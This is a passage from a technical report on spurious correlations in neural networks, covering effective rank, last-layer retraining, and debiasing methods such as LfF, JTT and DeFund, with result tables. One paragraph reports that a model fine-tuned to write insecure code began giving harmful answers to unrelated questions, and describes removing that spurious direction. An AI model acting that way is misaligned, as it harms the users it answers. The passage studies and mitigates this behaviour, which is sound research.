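Flipping labels tested the prediction by making the core attribute a less reliable predictor of the label. On images that combine digits with photographs, the effect of ERM training after refitting ranged from a gain of 6.7 percentage points to a loss of 12, depending on which attribute was noisier. On Waterbirds, ERM training became harmful at 6% label noise, just above the 5% of images with the unexpected background. At 10% noise, the loss was 5.5 points. Mislabeled data can therefore make the core attribute harder to recover even when the bias ratio is unchanged.

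### Core and spurious attributes in the same units

Even when refitting raises accuracy, the model may still rely partly on the spurious attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Nearly half of the benign cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches into some malignant images to test the missing combination.

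Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. The new classifier gave zero weight to 96% of the units in the representation. Activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a unit responds to, showed that some of the remaining units responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. DFR can change the weight of such a unit but cannot separate its two responses. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

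Chew and Wang trace much of this mixing to average pooling, the step in many convolutional networks that replaces each feature map with its average over the image. The core and spurious attributes often activate the same map at different positions, and pooling combines them into a single number. To measure the effect, they replaced one attribute of an image at a time and calculated how much of the total change in the output came from the core attribute. On images that combine digits and photographs, the share was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% after DFR.

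Some networks encode attributes separately instead. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial binary inputs and found that separate groups of hidden units learned the core and the spurious feature. Refitting worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. The networks eventually learned the core feature even when the two features agreed in 99% of samples, but they took longer when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated. So when a core attribute seems lost, the network may not have had time to learn it yet.

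### Remedies for weak and lost features

If a feature is only weakly encoded, refitting the classifier on balanced data is enough to recover it, provided that noise does not obscure it. Another option is to strengthen the weak directions before fitting, as Holstege and colleagues do with whitening.

Recent methods try to refit without group labels. The strongest current one is CHORD, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. It keeps the original network frozen and uses several networks' representations to guess which samples are bias-conflicting. Its worst-group accuracy is 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly above DFR's. On chest X-rays it raises worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but lowers average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%. Li and colleagues state that the method works only if core features can be recovered from the frozen representation.

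If the last hidden layer mixes the attributes but an earlier one keeps them apart, retraining the part in between can be enough. Chew and Wang replaced average pooling with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position in the image, and trained it together with a new classifier on balanced data. The core attribute's share of the effect on the output rose to 95.2%, almost the same as in a network trained without the spurious correlation. On coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, the module did no better than DFR.

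If a feature is lost from every layer that a new classifier can use, the classifier cannot restore it. The network itself then needs further training on data in which the spurious attribute is not enough to predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with pictures of cars and trucks suggests that a few bias-conflicting samples can make a large difference, since the vehicle was recoverable when such samples made up 1% of the data.

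If the feature was present before training, it can also be protected. Ye and colleagues froze the strongest principal components of a pretrained network's representation, which made up a quarter of the final features, and trained the rest with ERM. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, accuracy on the worse background after refitting was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% when they trained every feature with ERM.

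## Whether effective rank can detect a spurious correlation

Suppose someone trains an image classifier on their own data and finds that its last hidden layer has an effective rank of 12. To conclude that the classifier relies on a spurious attribute, they would need to know what the rank would have been without that attribute, how large a difference matters, and that nothing else caused the difference.

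Park and colleagues got a baseline by training a second network on data with randomly assigned colours. To do the same with ordinary data, a researcher must know which attribute to randomise. A researcher who knows that can instead measure worst-group accuracy, which shows the harm directly.

Even with a baseline, there may be no usable threshold. In the digit and colour code described earlier, the biased network that encodes the digit only weakly has an effective rank of 12.2 on randomly coloured images. Of the two networks that encode the digit at full strength, the one without the colour has a rank of 9 and the one with it has a rank of 18. The biased network falls between them, so no single cutoff separates it from both.

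Ordinary variation between networks also makes biased ones harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that effective ranks are normally distributed with a mean of 20 for sound networks and 16 for biased ones, and that differences in training settings give both groups a standard deviation of 4. Flagging every network below 18 catches 69% of the biased networks but also flags 31% of the sound ones. If one network in ten is biased, only about 20% of the flagged networks are biased. If matching the training settings cut the standard deviation to 1, 83% of the flagged networks would be biased.

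### Other causes of a low rank

Many ordinary choices change the effective rank. An experimenter who trains both networks can keep most of these choices the same, but someone who downloads a single finished model cannot.

| Cause | Effect on the effective rank of representations | Can two networks share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Deeper networks tend to have lower rank | Yes |
| Width of the layer | Wider layers tend to have higher rank | Yes |
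| Weight decay | Lowers it in some settings and raises it in others | Yes |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Varies | Yes, though the best settings may differ |
| Number of classes | Neural collapse pushes the rank towards one less than this number | Only if they perform the same task |
| Length of training | Can lower the rank long after the network fits its data | Only in part |
| Images used for the measurement | Less varied images give a lower rank | Yes |

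Weight decay favours low rank in Wang and Jacot's linear networks, and it lowered the rank in one of Park and colleagues' experiments. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found the opposite when they trained 108 small language models with different settings. Stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of both the last layer's representations and the unembedding matrix, which turns each of those representations into a score for every item in the vocabulary.

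The same models show that effective rank can be only loosely related to performance. Among models with 28 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and nearly the same loss, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among models with 4 million, the range was 10% to 80%. Performance on unfamiliar kinds of text tracked the loss on familiar text rather than the rank.

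A small difference in architecture may also matter. Kulkarni and colleagues copied the configuration of the model Pythia-14M but ran the two main parts of each layer one after the other instead of in parallel. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix dropped sharply late in training in Pythia-14M, but not in their version.

Training length is the hardest cause to control. After the same number of steps, the biased network has probably collapsed further. If training stops at the same loss instead, the networks have trained for different numbers of steps. Recording the rank throughout training and comparing the networks at both equal steps and equal loss partly solves this.

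Effective rank may not move in one direction during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The effective rank of the models' representations fell early in training, grew two- to threefold, then fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily. Two checkpoints of one model can therefore differ greatly in rank even though they learned from the same data source.

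### Compressible networks that resist spurious correlations

Networks can become more compressible and less biased at the same time. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* by training networks with a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They used Colored MNIST with 2.5% bias-conflicting samples, Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 10%, Waterbirds, and CelebA.

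They also used several less common datasets. Each image in Double MNIST contains two digits, and the brighter one is the spurious attribute. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph, which determines the label, with a digit that usually agrees with the label. In the parity dataset, each input consists of two lists of zeros and ones. The label depends on whether the longer list contains an odd number of ones, and the spurious attribute is whether the shorter list does.

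Prunability measures how much of its unbiased accuracy a network keeps when up to 90% of its neurons or convolutional kernels are removed. Activation compressibility measures how well the largest few entries of a representation approximate the whole vector. The table gives the lowest and highest values across learning rates. Accuracy, prunability and activation compressibility generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

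| Dataset and network | Unbiased accuracy (%) | Prunability | Activation compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, fully connected | 55.3–85.7 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5 | 0.25–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-18 | 85.4–95.6 | 0.29–0.71 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.2–47.8 | 0.27–0.80 | 0.38–0.63 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5 | 0.31–0.74 | 0.29–0.34 |
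| CelebA, Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2 (worst group) | 0.34–0.61 | 0.27–0.58 |

Their explanation starts from the early part of training, when the network classifies mostly by the spurious attribute. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it misclassifies bias-conflicting samples very confidently, and these samples dominate the loss. For example, suppose a two-class task has 39 bias-aligned samples for every bias-conflicting one. If the correct class's output is 1 higher than the other class's for each aligned sample and 1 lower for the conflicting one, the conflicting sample contributes about 10% of the cross-entropy loss. If all outputs are five times as large, it contributes 95%. Training then pushes the network away from the spurious attribute, much as it would if the bias-conflicting samples were given more weight.

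Both compressibility measures differ from effective rank. Suppose a representation has 100 entries, and each image activates only one of them, with all 100 used equally often. The ten largest entries of any vector reproduce it perfectly, so its compressibility is 1, but the effective rank (without subtracting the mean) is 100, the highest possible. If every image instead activates all 100 entries equally, the effective rank is 1 but the compressibility is 0.05.

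The results therefore do not contradict Park and colleagues, but they suggest a problem for a detector. At higher learning rates, the representations within each class also became more similar to one another. A measure of class separation, which equals 1 when all representations of a class point in the same direction, ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 for ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues did not measure effective rank, but if this greater similarity lowered it, as neural collapse does, the more robust networks had the lower rank, the opposite of the pattern a detector would rely on.

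### The rank of weights and other kinds of robustness

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, link high effective rank to robustness, but they measure the rank of weights, and by robustness they mean that a network keeps what it has learned when further training forces it to memorise new data. They trained single-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 67, a task with no spurious attribute.

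An experiment compared two networks with perfect test accuracy and the same overall weight size. One network was trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, and the other was found with a sampling method that favours solutions surrounded by many similarly good ones. Both were then trained on 500 new examples with random labels along with the original data. Test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the sampled one. The gap narrowed when the new examples followed a rule similar to the original one.

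Before this second stage, the sampled network had a much higher effective rank than the AdamW network in most layers. The effective rank was 96.8 versus 2.2 in the query matrix, one of the weight matrices in the attention mechanism, and 116.1 versus 48.1 in the first layer of the feed-forward part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra directions act as a buffer. But they started from only one network of each type and repeated only the second stage with different random seeds. The two networks also differ in ways other than rank, so the experiment cannot show that rank caused the difference.

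Kulkarni and colleagues found no such benefit in their language models. After fine-tuning, the models with the lowest-rank unembedding matrices tended to perform best on the original kind of text. The two findings may be compatible, because the effective ranks of Zhang and colleagues' two networks were similar in the unembedding matrices (70.7 and 73.3) and differed greatly only in other layers.

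Studies disagree on whether low-rank weights make networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to the input chosen to cause errors. Zhang and colleagues review work by Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), who found that training on such altered inputs lowers the rank of the weights, and that a penalty favouring low rank improves robustness. But Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that networks with lower-rank weights were easier to attack.

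Their explanation is that concentrating weights of a fixed total size in a few directions makes the strongest direction stronger. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has the same sum of squared singular values as a matrix with a single singular value of 2, but only the second can double the size of a small change to the input. In their main test of this idea, they held the total size constant while increasing the penalty on the singular values. A penalty that also shrinks the weights would partly cancel the effect, which may explain why the studies disagree.

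None of this is strong evidence about the representations that Park and colleagues measured, because the effective rank of a model's weights doesn't determine that of its representations. A linear layer with full-rank weights still produces representations of rank 2 at most if its inputs take only two distinct values. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix had little correlation with that of the last layer's representations.

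### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied both effective rank and spurious correlations in language models, but rarely together. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on data with 10% or 90% spuriousness, and found that performance often, but not always, got worse at the higher level. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests whether reward models favour long answers or answers that agree with the user. Both studies evaluate models by their outputs. It is hard to find studies that measure effective rank in language models as a known spurious correlation grows, so the evidence for the link comes from small image classifiers.

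Li, Agrawal and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model through three stages of further training. The effective rank of its representations rose while it learned from example answers and then from human preferences, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers associate the rise with a closer fit to the quirks of the training data, and the fall with less varied solutions. If they are right, reliance on accidental features can accompany a higher rank rather than a lower one. These are the most closely related measurements, but the evidence is correlational, and the data contain no known spurious attribute.

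The singular values of a language model's weights are probably even less useful. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared the weights of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after further training. The cosine similarity between the old and new singular values exceeded 0.9999 every time, even where behaviour had changed a lot. When they undid only the part of the update that rescales the original singular directions, average scores on mathematics tests stayed within 4.3 percentage points of the fully trained model's in 24 of 25 cases. Most of what the models had learned lay in how the weights connect directions, which effective rank does not measure.

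Comparing a model with its own starting point may be more promising. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look at the change in the weights instead of the final weights. They assume that a spurious factor, such as a malicious persona shared by all the training examples, pushes the weights the same way every time, while the task itself pushes them in many directions. They prove that the top singular directions of the change then match the spurious factor with a similarity of at least

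1 − 2m/(s√r),

minus a term that shrinks with more data. Here s is the average strength of the spurious push, m is the strength of the average task push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the spurious push is five times as strong and the task spreads over 16 directions, the similarity is at least 0.9.

When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking further change along the top direction removed those answers and kept 98% of task performance. But every update has a top direction, whether or not the data contain a spurious correlation. If the theorem's assumptions fail, it guarantees nothing about what that direction encodes. They therefore recommend inspecting the direction and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove it.

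### Comparing matched networks

On this evidence, effective rank can be used in a similar but more limited way for image classifiers, as a reason to examine one of two networks more closely.

1. Train several networks on each of two datasets that differ in the suspected correlation, for example because one comes from an additional hospital. Keep the architecture, the number of samples and the training settings the same.
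2. Compute the effective rank of every network on the same held-out images, preferably ones in which the suspected attribute is unrelated to the label.
3. If the two groups differ by more than the networks within each group do, look at the images with the highest and lowest values along each dominant direction. Then fit linear probes for the core attribute and the suspected one, using only those directions.
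4. Exchange the dominant part of the representation between images, as Morwani and colleagues did, and check whether the answers change. A direction can encode an attribute that the classifier ignores.

The third step distinguishes networks that we would misjudge by rank alone. In the digit and colour code, the biased network with an effective rank of 12.2 has nine dominant directions, from which a probe can identify the colour perfectly but the digit no better than chance. For the unbiased network with a rank of 9, the reverse is true.

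The weaker directions need probes too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from the representations of a one-billion-parameter language model, and its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions hardly changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about chance level. Inspecting only the dominant directions of that model would have missed nearly everything it used to answer the questions.

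## Rank regularisation as a way to find bias-conflicting samples

Effective rank is a poor detector of spurious correlations, but Park and colleagues lower it during training to find bias-conflicting samples. Lowering it makes a network so biased that most of the training samples it misclassifies, its error set, are bias-conflicting. The method doesn't need labels for the spurious attribute. A second network can then train on the same data with extra weight on the error set.

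Precision and recall measure the quality of such an error set. Precision is the share of the error set that is bias-conflicting, and recall is the share of all bias-conflicting training samples that the error set contains. Recall is low if the biased network has memorised the bias-conflicting samples, and precision is low if the network misclassifies many bias-aligned samples.

### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

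Earlier methods often used expert knowledge of a particular bias to build the biased model. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure* (LfF), assumed only that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core attribute. They had found that a spurious correlation does little harm unless this is true. With the digit as the label and colour as the spurious attribute, training on Colored MNIST at a bias ratio of 99% gave an unbiased accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they swapped the two attributes, accuracy was 99.97% after biased training and 100% after unbiased training. When colour was the spurious attribute, the loss on bias-aligned samples fell to almost zero early in training, while the loss on bias-conflicting samples first rose and fell only later.

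LfF trains a biased and a debiased network at the same time. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy,

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a sample with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 4%. Samples that are easy early in training therefore dominate the rest of it.

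The debiased network minimises ordinary cross-entropy, but each sample has the weight

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased),

where CE is a network's cross-entropy loss on that sample. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a bias-conflicting sample a probability of 0.01 and the debiased network gives it 0.5. The weight is then 0.87. For a bias-aligned sample with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.7, it is 0.03.

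At a bias ratio of 99%, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on Colored MNIST and from 22.7% to 41.4% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The gain depended on how strongly the biased network relied on the bias. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy, it also learned some digit shapes, and the debiased network reached only 49.9% on Colored MNIST, no better than ERM.

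Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), simplified the procedure. They train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data), and collect the training samples that it misclassifies in an error set E. They then train a new network with the loss

λ_up Σ_E ℓ + Σ_(not E) ℓ,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on a sample and λ_up is the extra weight. Stopping early keeps the first network from memorising the bias-conflicting samples. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is the only method in it that uses group labels for the training data.

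| Dataset | ERM (%) | LfF (%) | JTT (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

These results still required some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on a labeled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, and LfF's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. The validation set could be small, though, as JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labeled validation images.

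On Waterbirds, JTT's error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but a smaller share of the landbirds on water, the other bias-conflicting group. Liu and colleagues' figures for each group imply an error set of about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. Recall over all 240 bias-conflicting images is thus only about 49%, and more than half of the error set is bias-aligned.

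The bias-aligned images in the error set were useful. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, so giving them more weight partly corrects the class imbalance. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Higher precision therefore does not always produce a better final model.

### The rank loss

Park and colleagues make the first network biased by adding a term to its training loss. For a batch of inputs, they subtract the mean from each of the d components of the representation and compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ between every two components i and j. The rank loss is

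ℓ_reg = −S, where S = Σᵢ Σ_(j≠i) Cᵢⱼ².

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ_reg times this term, so a stronger correlation between two components, positive or negative, lowers the total. The rank loss does not use labels.

Its effect on dimension follows from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix C. They add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is d because every component has a correlation of 1 with itself. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, which is d + S. The participation ratio is the square of the first sum divided by the second, so

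participation ratio of C = d² / (d + S).

Minimising the rank loss is therefore the same as minimising this participation ratio. For 256 components, the ratio is 256 if they are uncorrelated, 72 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, 4.0 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if all are perfectly correlated.

This differs slightly from the effective rank that fell in Park and colleagues' measurements. They computed effective rank from the representations themselves, while the correlation matrix rescales every component to the same variance. The participation ratio also mostly reflects the strong directions, but the biased networks differed mainly in the weak ones. A network could therefore satisfy the rank loss and still have a fairly high effective rank.

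Some self-supervised methods do nearly the opposite and try to stop the components of a representation from duplicating one another. VICReg penalises covariance between different components, and Barlow Twins penalises correlations between them across two altered copies of each image.

The rank loss does not refer to any spurious attribute, and low rank alone does not favour colour over digit shape. The preference for colour must come from the rest of training. The network probably learns colour first because it is simpler, and the rank loss then penalises adding directions for digit shape.

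The rank loss seems to need an assumption similar to LfF's, that the spurious attribute is easier to learn, although Park and colleagues contrast their method with LfF on this point. One of their experiments supports the need for this assumption. They pasted handwritten digits onto photographs of objects and trained encoders (networks that produce representations) with SimCLR, the self-supervised method described earlier. As they strengthened the rank loss, linear probes became better at recognising the digit relative to the object. Training used no labels, so a correlation with the label cannot explain this change. If the core attribute were the simpler one, the rank loss might well strengthen the network's reliance on it instead.

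### Precision and recall of the error set

Park and colleagues compared the error sets of networks trained with and without the rank loss on three datasets, each with a bias ratio of 95%.

| Dataset | Biased model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 85.59 | 19.76 |
| | Rank loss | 98.83 | 95.91 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ERM | 52.03 | 0.06 |
| | Rank loss | 71.39 | 51.43 |
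| Waterbirds | ERM | 37.84 | 11.67 |
| | JTT | 48.95 | 48.75 |
| | Rank loss | 54.77 | 55.01 |

The ERM network for Corrupted CIFAR-10 had memorised nearly all its bias-conflicting training images, so its errors were useless for finding them. The rank loss made this memorisation much harder, which fits the earlier decoder experiment, where the digit seemed to disappear from the representation. On test images, a stronger rank loss lowered accuracy mainly on bias-conflicting samples and had a fairly small effect on bias-aligned ones.

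The gain over JTT is small. The Waterbirds percentages correspond to 28 bias-conflicting images among 74 errors for ERM, 117 among 239 for JTT, and 132 among 241 for the rank loss. The 15-image difference between the rank loss and JTT could be partly chance, because the comparison includes no measure of variation between training runs. The large gains on the other two datasets are over ERM without early stopping, which is a much weaker baseline.

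The rank loss can also make a network biased when ordinary training hardly does. Park and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST at a bias ratio of 60%. The ERM network classified 97.8% of bias-conflicting test images correctly. The network trained with the rank loss correctly classified only 38.2% of these images, but 96.3% of bias-aligned ones. The rank-loss network's error set had a precision of 91.6% and a recall of 61.0%.

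This makes the method useful for finding samples that go against a moderate correlation. It also means that the biased network's errors are not evidence that an ordinary network would rely on the same attribute. If the data contain no spurious correlation, the misclassified samples may just be the ones that are hardest to classify with few directions.

### Two spurious attributes at once

Real data can contain several spurious correlations. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) introduced a method called DebiAN and a dataset called Multi-Color MNIST, whose images have a different background colour on each side of the digit. The left colour agrees with the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%.

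The table compares the biased networks. A useful one should have low accuracy whenever either colour conflicts with the digit.

| Left colour | Right colour | ERM (%) | LfF (%) | Rank loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 96.6 | 98.8 | 41.6 |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 29.3 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 7.6 | 1.3 | 6.1 |

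LfF's biased network relied almost entirely on the left colour, so it made few errors when only the right colour conflicted. The rank loss produced a network that relied on both colours, so its errors can also point to samples that conflict with the weaker attribute.

The next table shows the accuracy of the final networks, where higher is better. Park and colleagues gave each sample in the error set 50 times the normal weight. They call this supervised version of their method DeRank.

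| Left colour | Right colour | LfF (%) | DebiAN (%) | DeRank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 4.7 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 98.6 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.1 | 16.0 | 18.3 |

LfF only exchanged one spurious attribute for the other. It gave more weight to images in which the colour on the left conflicted with the label, and in nearly all of those the colour on the right still matched the label. DeRank did much better when one colour conflicted with the label, but when both did, its accuracy was only 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

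The makeup of the error set probably explains this. If the two colours conflict independently, both do so in only 0.05% of training images. Even a perfect error set would consist of 83% images in which only the right colour conflicts, 16% in which only the left one does, and less than 1% in which both do. Giving all these images the same extra weight trains the network to select which colour to use, which requires only a little information about shape. Similarly, the networks in Du's experiment used a photograph only to choose between the options that a digit did not rule out.

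### DeFund

DeRank needs a label for every training image. Park and colleagues' main method, DeFund, trains its encoders without labels and needs them only for the task that follows.

1. **Train two encoders without labels.** Both use SimCLR on the same images. The biased encoder also has the rank loss, applied to its representations, while the main encoder does not.
2. **Correct the classifier.** Freeze the biased encoder, fit a linear classifier on its representations, and collect the misclassified training samples in an error set. Then fit a linear classifier on the frozen main encoder, giving the error set extra weight.

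The weighted loss has the same form as JTT's. When only some images have labels, stage 2 uses those images and fine-tunes the whole main network instead of fitting only a classifier. In both cases, the biased classifier is linear and its encoder is frozen, which limits how many bias-conflicting samples it can memorise.

Park and colleagues tested DeFund on photographs of faces. In UTKFace (age), the label is gender and the spurious attribute is age (child or adult). In UTKFace (gender), the label is whether the person is white and the spurious attribute is gender. About 91% of training images are bias-aligned in both datasets. In CelebA (makeup), the label is heavy makeup, the spurious attribute is gender, and the bias ratio is 80%. The table gives bias-conflicting accuracy.

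| Method | UTKFace (age) (%) | UTKFace (gender) (%) | CelebA (makeup) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 36.4 | 56.3 | 46.9 |
| SimCLR with rank loss | 26.6 | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| SimCLR, extra weight on its own errors | 53.0 | 58.3 | 50.1 |
| DeFund | 59.5 | 63.7 | 58.4 |
| ERM | 45.4 | 65.7 | 54.2 |
| JTT | 63.8 | 71.2 | 62.4 |
| EnD, which uses labels for the spurious attribute | 45.3 | 75.5 | 57.3 |

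DeFund improves on SimCLR by 23.1 percentage points on UTKFace (age), but only part of that gain comes from the rank loss. Giving extra weight to SimCLR's own errors, with no separate biased encoder, already provides 16.6 of those points. On the other two tasks, the biased encoder accounts for most of the gain, contributing 5.4 of 7.4 points on UTKFace (gender) and 8.3 of 11.5 on CelebA (makeup).

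The biased encoder helps by finding more bias-conflicting samples. On UTKFace (age), recall rose from 44.6% to 75.9%, while precision hardly changed at about 68%. Bias-conflicting images make up 9% of the training set, but they account for about 37% of the total weight when the samples identified by the encoder get an extra weight of 10. They would account for about 30% if SimCLR's own errors were used to identify the samples.

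The error sets were worse on the other tasks. On UTKFace (gender), recall rose from 39.6% to 50.9%, but precision fell from 33.4% to 30.0%, so seven in ten of the selected images were bias-aligned. On CelebA (makeup), recall rose only from 28.2% to 32.5%. DeFund still improved accuracy on both tasks, which again suggests that an error set can help without being very accurate.

Supervised methods outperformed DeFund in much of the comparison. JTT had higher bias-conflicting accuracy on all three tasks, and ERM had higher unbiased accuracy on all three, although by only 0.4 points on UTKFace (age). These methods use labels to train the whole network, while DeFund uses them only to train a linear classifier, so Park and colleagues don't present the linear test as a direct comparison with supervised methods.

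Other ways of pretraining and constraining the encoder also worked to some extent. On UTKFace (age), DeFund raised bias-conflicting accuracy from 28.2% to 60.4% with SimSiam, another self-supervised method, and from 32.3% to 53.9% with VICReg. When Park and colleagues replaced the rank loss with a penalty on the sum of the singular values, the SimCLR version reached 53.9% instead of 59.5%. The lower accuracy is consistent with their earlier finding that the sum barely changes with the bias ratio on Colored MNIST.

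### Few labels and chest X-rays

Unlabeled images should help most when labels are scarce. Park and colleagues kept the labels of only 10% of the CelebA training images and let the self-supervised methods use the rest without labels. On CelebA (makeup), DeFund's accuracy on bias-conflicting samples was 60.5%, compared with 50.5% for SimCLR, 51.5% for both ERM and JTT, and 55.7% for the best method that used labels for the spurious attribute. On a version of the hair-colour task with reduced class imbalance, DeFund reached 75.1% and JTT 70.6%.

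This is the most practical of the comparisons, but it does not isolate the effect of the rank loss. DeFund was trained on ten times as many images as JTT. SimCLR was trained on the same images as DeFund, but without extra weight on errors. A fairer control would be to fine-tune the SimCLR network with extra weight on its own errors, as in the linear test.

Park and colleagues tested DeRank on a mixture of chest X-rays from two collections that *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) introduced. The task is to tell images with pneumonia from those with no finding. Most pneumonia images come from one collection and most no-finding images from the other, so a network can rely on differences in how the images were made. Park and colleagues used 8,000 training images and give the "bias ratio" as 10%, but they mean the share of bias-conflicting images, so the bias ratio as used so far in this report is 90%.

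| Method | Bias-conflicting accuracy (%) | Unbiased accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7 | 67.8 |
| LfF | 25.2 | 60.8 |
| JTT | 47.9 | 68.9 |
| EnD, which uses labels for the spurious attribute | 50.4 | 71.8 |
| DeRank | 56.8 | 69.8 |

The rank loss raised the error set's recall from 54.3% to 70.4% and its precision from 52.2% to 55.9%. But the unbiased test set has only 250 images, about 125 of them bias-conflicting. DeRank's lead over EnD is about eight images, which could be due to the choice of test images. Its lead of about 19 images over ERM is more convincing.

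### How the models were chosen

Park and colleagues report the models with the highest bias-conflicting accuracy on the test set, among those that also improved on the baseline's unbiased accuracy. Choosing models this way makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new images, and it requires someone to know which test samples are bias-conflicting.

The first drawback is probably minor for the largest gains. The UTKFace experiments covered five strengths of the rank loss and three extra weights, or 15 combinations. If all 15 were equally good and their measured accuracies varied randomly with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best would look about 1.7 points better than it was. That cannot account for a gain of 23 points, but it could matter when two methods are close.

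The second is more serious because DeFund is meant for data whose biases nobody has labelled. The performance of JTT, a similar method, falls steeply without a labelled validation set, and Park and colleagues do not show how DeFund performs when its settings are chosen without one. Estimated labels may not be good enough. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), inaccurate labels for the spurious attribute led to the selection of a model that generalised poorly, although a better one was among the candidates.

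### Later methods

Later papers that test the rank loss or DeFund directly are hard to find. JTT remains a common baseline, for example in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026). *SAGE* also reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, a newer method, without group labels, even for validation.

To find bias-conflicting samples, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, train two biased networks side by side. Both networks learn from samples they both classify confidently and ignore samples that neither classifies confidently. If only one network is confident about a sample, it has probably memorised that sample and is trained to forget it. The researchers also average the networks' outputs over many epochs to avoid having to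 choose when to stop training. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) instead measures how strongly each training sample influences the model's prediction for that same sample.

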